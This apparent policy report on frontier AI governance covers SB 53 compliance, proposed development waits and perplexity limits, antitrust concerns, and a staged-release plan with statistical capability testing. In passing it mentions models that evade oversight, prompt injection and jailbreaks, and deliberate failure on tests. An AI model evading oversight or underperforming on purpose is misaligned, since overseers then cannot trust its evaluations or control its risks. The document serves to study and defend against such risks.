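SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable, but only if the promise is in the document the company uses to comply. OpenAI complies through its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law requires. The promise to halt development at Critical appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so California probably could not penalize OpenAI just for breaking it. Anthropic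 also uses a separate document to comply with SB 53.

The governance framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the governance framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that evade oversight. A company can also change its rules. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them.

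The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A capability jump at a less careful company could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards.

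### Amodei's proposed wait

In late 2026, company leaders began to propose limits on the pace of development itself. In October, Anthropic set a deadline of January 15, 2027 for a policy framework on the subject, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would soon offer its own proposals.

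In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) proposed US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

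The wait would address a weakness in the current rules by preventing a company from immediately using a much stronger model to develop its successor. Its length of 60 to 90 days is realistic for some tasks. Anthropic took 63 days from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5 with new safeguards, and OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra was Critical. Building a harder test from scratch would take longer than the wait if the five months AISI took for Zero Energy is typical.

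Whether a developer has to wait depends on how the rule defines "much stronger." If the rule used general ability alone, a jump in one dangerous skill might not trigger the wait. Astra, for example, broke into a network that Sol never could, even though its general ability was almost exactly on trend.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had voluntarily paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but it is shorter than the wait he wants the law to require.

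### OpenAI's proposed limits and the dispute over perplexity

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

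Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It comes directly from the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 2.2 per token has a perplexity of about 9, which means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

The measure helps with planning because developers can predict a model's loss from smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A company could therefore estimate before training whether a model would exceed an agreed limit. It could rarely do this with a hacking test on which every earlier model scored zero.

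Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's first objection is strong for capability jumps. Training in written reasoning let DeepSeek's R1 complete far more additions in a single turn than V3 could. Such training can greatly improve what a model does without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a model could make such a jump without triggering a perplexity limit.

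The other two objections follow from this. A company close to the limit could shift its effort from improving text prediction to reinforcement learning, which the limit would hardly restrict. It might also choose test text that its model predicts badly, or submit an early version for measurement. Independent testers with secret texts could prevent some of this gaming, but perplexity would still not reflect some skills. It might work better alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities.

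### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. The charge has some merit, because audits and resident evaluators would take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a new competitor's. But the wait would hurt the company that had just built the strongest model most, and that is often Anthropic. How much the rules would protect established companies depends largely on whether smaller developers are exempt. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

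Antitrust law poses a more immediate problem for voluntary agreements, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

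The antitrust concern applies more to Altman and Brockman's proposal than to Amodei's, since companies that obey a law aren't making a private agreement. OpenAI has said it will develop voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support". In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could clarify whether companies may share test results after a jump, or agree on how long to wait before using the new model.

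## How can a staged-release plan prepare for a jump?

Whatever rules governments and companies agree on, a developer still has to decide what to do when a model turns out far more capable than expected. Many of the preparations take months, so they have to start before anyone knows whether there will be a jump. The plan below lists the steps in chronological order. Developers and evaluators have tried most of them, at least in part, and the rest are proposals.

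| Time | Step | Tried in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Choose tests with headroom | Yes, by OpenAI and AISI |
| Before training | Set triggers that allow for a jump | Partly: Anthropic set a margin but could not measure it |
| Before training | Prepare for one level above the forecast | Yes, by OpenAI for its "High" level |
| During training | Test checkpoints | Partly: OpenAI tested Astra during development, but has no fixed schedule |
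| During training | Restrict internal use until tests are done | Yes, by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Before release | Test with a determined user's budget and tools | Yes, by AISI |
| Before release | Rerun the previous model | Yes, on some tests |
| Before release | Make enough attempts to rule out the dangerous level | Proposed |
| After release | Widen access when stated conditions are met | Partly: the conditions were general |
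| After release | Retest when tools, prices or harnesses change | Partly: mostly proposed |

### Before training

The company needs tests that its current model mostly fails, because a nearly saturated test can't show how far the next model has advanced. A good test can take months to build, as Zero Energy did. The company also needs to retire old tests. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, because recent models had saturated them.

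The next step is to set a trigger, a score that starts the next stage of preparation. It has to be far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to act. If the company measures ability as a time horizon that doubles regularly, then

trigger = dangerous level / 2^((I + P + J) / D)

where I is the number of months between tests, P is the number of months it takes to prepare safeguards, J is an allowance for a jump, in months of progress, and D is the doubling time in months. Suppose the dangerous level is a horizon of 16 hours, safeguards take 2 months and the doubling time is 4.7 months. The 7-month allowance below is Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend.

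| | No allowance for a jump | 7-month allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months | 4.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Tests every month | 10.3 hours | 3.7 hours |

Testing more often lets the company set a higher trigger and have fewer false alarms. If tests are rare and the allowance is realistic, the trigger is so low that a current model may already have passed it, in which case the company should start preparing at once.

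A margin like this is hard to get right. Anthropic's first safety policy included a "6x scaling buffer", meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin and that it had no method that could predict one with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, an assumption that fails when there is a jump.

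A simpler trigger for extra risk assessment is whether a new model is clearly more capable than a named earlier one. Anthropic adopted this kind of trigger when it found it increasingly difficult and subjective to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research. It promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This means the work starts whether or not anyone can show that a model has crossed the threshold.

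The company also has to prepare safeguards for one level above its forecast. In 2025, OpenAI explained that it had until then been confident its models were safe to release because their capabilities were limited. A jump can remove those limits before safeguards are ready to replace them.

OpenAI has tried planning one capability level ahead. According to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), scores on hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In December, OpenAI began to plan as though each new model could reach "High" and announced a program of tiered access for defenders. It released the first model it treated as High in February. If it had then applied the same rule to the next level, "Critical", it would have had about six months to prepare before Astra's test results arrived.

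Instead, much of that work happened under pressure in August. In The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that with AI, "you should expect the unexpected".

Access tiers also need early preparation, because someone has to vet the users. Axios reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it wanted to open Mythos 5 to more vetted users but had no clear timeline. Anthropic opened applications for its tiered program in October, six months after it announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI had announced its own program the previous December and could use it when GPT-5.5-Cyber arrived in May.

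### During training

A company's employees may use a model for months before the public does, and a dangerous model can do harm during that time. The company should therefore test checkpoints during training as well as the finished model. OpenAI's August tests of Astra took place 27 days before release, which left some time to strengthen safeguards.

Frequent testing can lower the quality of each test. Anthropic once required a full round of tests every three months. It finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their methods, and some tests lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. It might work better to run a short automated test at every major checkpoint and a full round whenever a score passes the trigger.

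Internal use should widen in stages as well. IST reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before it let the model work more widely as an agent inside the company. OpenAI went further with Astra. It required the model to pass alignment tests, then restricted its use for an initial period before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

A day is too short to run the slowest hacking tests. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. A company could allow limited internal use after a quick review, but keep the model away from sensitive systems until the longer tests finish.

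Testing also creates copies of a model that may be dangerous. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk work.

### Before release

A company can't test a model with every tool and budget, so it has to decide whom it is worried about. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than searching for an absolute limit. For a hacking test, the company might assume a criminal group with $50,000, one month and the best public harness.

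The token budget should be large enough that raising it further doesn't let the model solve harder tasks. AISI is trying to define such "minimum informative budgets". In its tests, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours with 50 million. A company that set its trigger at 3.7 hours and tested with the smaller budget would have missed that the model had crossed it.

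A company should rerun the previous model on the same tests as the new one. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores in different system cards generally aren't comparable. If the old model's score changes for no clear reason, the rerun can also help the company find a mistake in its testing before release. OpenAI made such a mistake when it configured HealthBench, a test of medical advice, wrongly for Astra, and it corrected the scores on September 22.

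### A worked example: 12 failures, then 59

Suppose a company has trained Model B, the successor to Model A. The company is worried about one dangerous task, such as taking control of a well-defended test network, and decides that a success rate of 5% or more is too high.

Model B fails all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5% would do the same 54% of the time, so the company can't rule out that Model B is over the 5% threshold. If Model B failed all of 59 independent attempts, that probability would fall to 4.8%, and the company could rule out a success rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence.

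Now suppose one of the 59 attempts succeeds. The observed success rate is 1.7%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 7.8%. Model B may be above the threshold, so the company should not release it as planned.

The company might want to keep testing after a success. A test with 93 attempts can allow one success and still rule out a 5% success rate. But if the company plans 59 attempts and adds another 34 only after seeing a success, a model has two ways to pass. A model with a success rate of exactly 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time, instead of 4.8% with the 59 attempts alone. The company therefore has to fix the number of attempts and the number of allowed successes before testing starts.

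| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate passes | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 54% | 11% |
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 24% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 13% |

A larger token budget can change the release decision even if the model stays the same. Suppose Model B fails all 59 attempts with 10 million tokens each, but succeeds in 4 of 59 with 100 million each. The first result still holds for users who stop at 10 million tokens, but a determined attacker wouldn't stop there, so the company should treat Model B as over the capability threshold.

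The company can't make this calculation if its test is saturated. Suppose it has no test of the dangerous task and relies on 100 easier hacking problems. Model A solved 97 of them, and Model B solves 99. A low score would have been reassuring, because a model that fails easy problems is unlikely to manage the hard task. With a score of 99, Model B could be slightly or far more capable than Model A. OpenAI accepts this limitation in some of its own tests, which can help rule out a capability level but can't establish that a model has reached it. Until the company has a harder test, it should assume that Model B may be over the line.

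Even 59 failures are useful only if the model had a fair chance and tried to succeed, because a broken tool or deliberate failure would produce the same result.

Where to set the line is also a judgment. If a model is right at the 5% line, a person who can make 14 attempts has slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. If the company finds that unacceptable and moves the line to 1%, it needs 299 failures in a row.

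### When is a delay worth its cost?

Suppose that releasing an over-the-line model without restrictions would cost society 100 units, and that a delay which prevents this harm costs 5. If p is the chance that the model is over the line, unrestricted release has an expected cost of 100p. Delay is cheaper when 100p is greater than 5, which means when p exceeds 5%. (This 5% is the chance that the model is dangerous, not the success rate that defines the line.) In general, delay is worth it when

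p > cost of delay / harm that the delay would prevent

| Harm from release | Share of harm prevented | Cost of delay | Delay if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 5 | 10% |

A staged release adds an option between unrestricted release and delay. Suppose limiting access to vetted users causes a loss of 2 units and prevents 80% of the harm. With the original figures of 100 for the harm and 5 for delay, unrestricted release has the lowest expected loss if p is below 2.5%, restricted release if p is between 2.5% and 15%, and delay if p is higher.

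The company still has to turn its test results into a value of p. The chance that a model is over the line depends on what the company expected before the test as well as on the result, so a result at 95% confidence doesn't mean that this chance is 5%. Suppose the company's forecast gave Model B a 30% chance of being over the line. For simplicity, suppose also that the model's true success rate is either 5% or 0.1%.

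| Test result | Chance that Model B is over the line | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 30% | Delay |
| 12 failures | 19% | Delay |
| 59 failures | 2.2% | Unrestricted release |
| 1 success in 59 attempts | 54% | Delay |

If the harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, delay would have the lowest expected loss even after 59 failures. For the worst risks, a test of this size may not be enough to justify release.

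The calculation leaves out who bears the losses. The company bears much of the loss from a delay, while strangers bear most of the harm from a release, so a company that counts only its own losses will release too early. A delay can also hurt the public, since defenders have to wait for a tool that could help them fix their software.

A company has reason to delay when the estimates are close, because it can usually recover from a late release, while the victims of a serious attack may not recover. However, waiting prevents harm only if someone uses the time to build safeguards, fix software or run better tests. All the figures are guesses, and although the calculation can show which guess matters most, it can't make a company's estimate of catastrophic harm more accurate.

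### After release: when to widen access

Both companies released their strongest models in stages, but with few measurable conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Anthropic had said that wider access to Mythos-class models would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. OpenAI gave Astra's paying customers only an approximate date. A clear plan would state in advance what evidence the company needs before each step, for example:

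- Outside testers have spent a set number of hours on the current safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.
- The company has reviewed a set number of sessions and found serious misuse in fewer than a stated share of them.
- Software makers have fixed a stated share of the severe flaws that early users found.
- The company can withdraw a function or suspend a group of users within hours, and has practiced doing so.

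The second condition is weaker than it looks. If the company reviews 3,000 sessions and finds no serious misuse, it can conclude at 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A rate just below that would still mean almost 10,000 cases in 10 million public sessions. The first users are also unusually trustworthy, so their good behavior shows little about how criminals would use the model. Attempts by skilled testers to break the safeguards are better evidence of that.

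A staged-release plan needs separate criteria for choosing vetted users. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants by their overall trustworthiness and by how beneficial their intended use was. Both criteria matter because even a trustworthy company may have no need for a model's most dangerous functions.

The company should also record what would make it reconsider. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its governance framework, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. Those conditions could trigger new tests. One obvious trigger is a new product, such as dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI added an appendix on dots to Astra's system card on September 29.

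### Gains without a new model

A released model can gain abilities even when the model itself stays the same. Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call these non-model gains. Inference gains come from using more computing power on a task. Systems gains come from what developers add to a model, such as better tools, a new harness or extra training for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from resources that few people have, such as classified data or special equipment.

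One example of an inference gain is DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In an IAPS example of a systems gain, small models, some from as early as late 2024, completed cyber ranges once researchers gave them tools and software to coordinate their work. Asset gains are the hardest to measure. A government might combine a model with its own secret collection of software flaws, and the model's developer could not test for that.

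Such gains can make a correct release decision out of date. Suppose Model B had a true success rate of 1% at release and passed its test. Over the next year, better harnesses and cheaper tokens double its odds of success three times. Its success rate is now 7.5%, above the threshold, although the company has not trained a new model.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, then retest released models. They also want companies that build much more capable systems on top of a model to test those systems. Cloud providers could look for unusual computing use combined with signs of dangerous content. The researchers consider this last proposal uncertain for legal, technical and commercial reasons, and they admit that forecasts of gains from outside the model aren't yet reliable enough to base safety decisions on.

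Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still limits what any harness can do, and that many of the most impressive agent systems used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that improvements outside the model let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level stays the same. That is reason enough to retest, because the number of people able to carry out an attack affects the risk.

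Retesting helps most when the developer can still change who has access. A developer can't take back an open-weight model, so it needs a larger safety margin for later capability gains before releasing one.

### Objections to the plan

Cautious rules will produce false alarms. In the worked example, a model with a true success rate of 1%, well below the line, still has a 45% chance of failing a 59-attempt test. If the test instead has 124 attempts and allows two successes, that chance falls to 13%. The extra 65 attempts would cost about $11,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. Failed runs may cost more, but false alarms are still a good reason to run longer tests. A company can also respond to a first alarm only with more testing, and delay release only if it finds stronger evidence.

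For most companies, the attempts are a small part of the burden. Building a hard test takes experts months, and precautions can interrupt other work. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face break-in, it temporarily stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. This burden is a strong reason not to apply the strictest rules to every model, but a weaker reason not to prepare early, since work that a company plans in advance should disrupt less than an emergency pause.

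Delay is harder to justify when competitors don't wait. Suppose a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model without safeguards, so that a delay prevents only 20 of the 100 units of harm. If the delay has a cost of 5, it is worth it only if p exceeds 25%. Companies have written this concern into their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying a model that could automate AI research if the company is clearly in the lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if the company no longer believes its lead is significant. OpenAI's framework also has a clause on competitors, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it.

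The objection is reasonable when a rival's release is close and certain. But companies often have to guess at their rivals' plans, and if each one assumes that the others won't wait, none of them will. This is less of a problem for restricted access than for delay, because the company can still earn money from the model and defenders can use it before the rival's version arrives.

Safeguards can also fail, and adding more of them helps less when they share weaknesses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests and fail independently, only 0.1% of requests get past all three. If the same trick defeats all three, 10% still get past. OpenAI tries to measure this weakness in two ways. In one test, a model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a series of attacks. In another, half of the attacks come from an automated attacker that OpenAI kept out of the model's training,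 which shows whether the model can also resist unfamiliar tricks.

No such test can cover every future attack, so the company should plan for the possibility that a safeguard fails after release. It could route risky requests to a weaker model, limit the most dangerous functions to vetted users, or withdraw those functions until it has a fix. OpenAI has a response team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks. Such a team's ability to contain a serious failure in a model like Astra is still largely untested in public.
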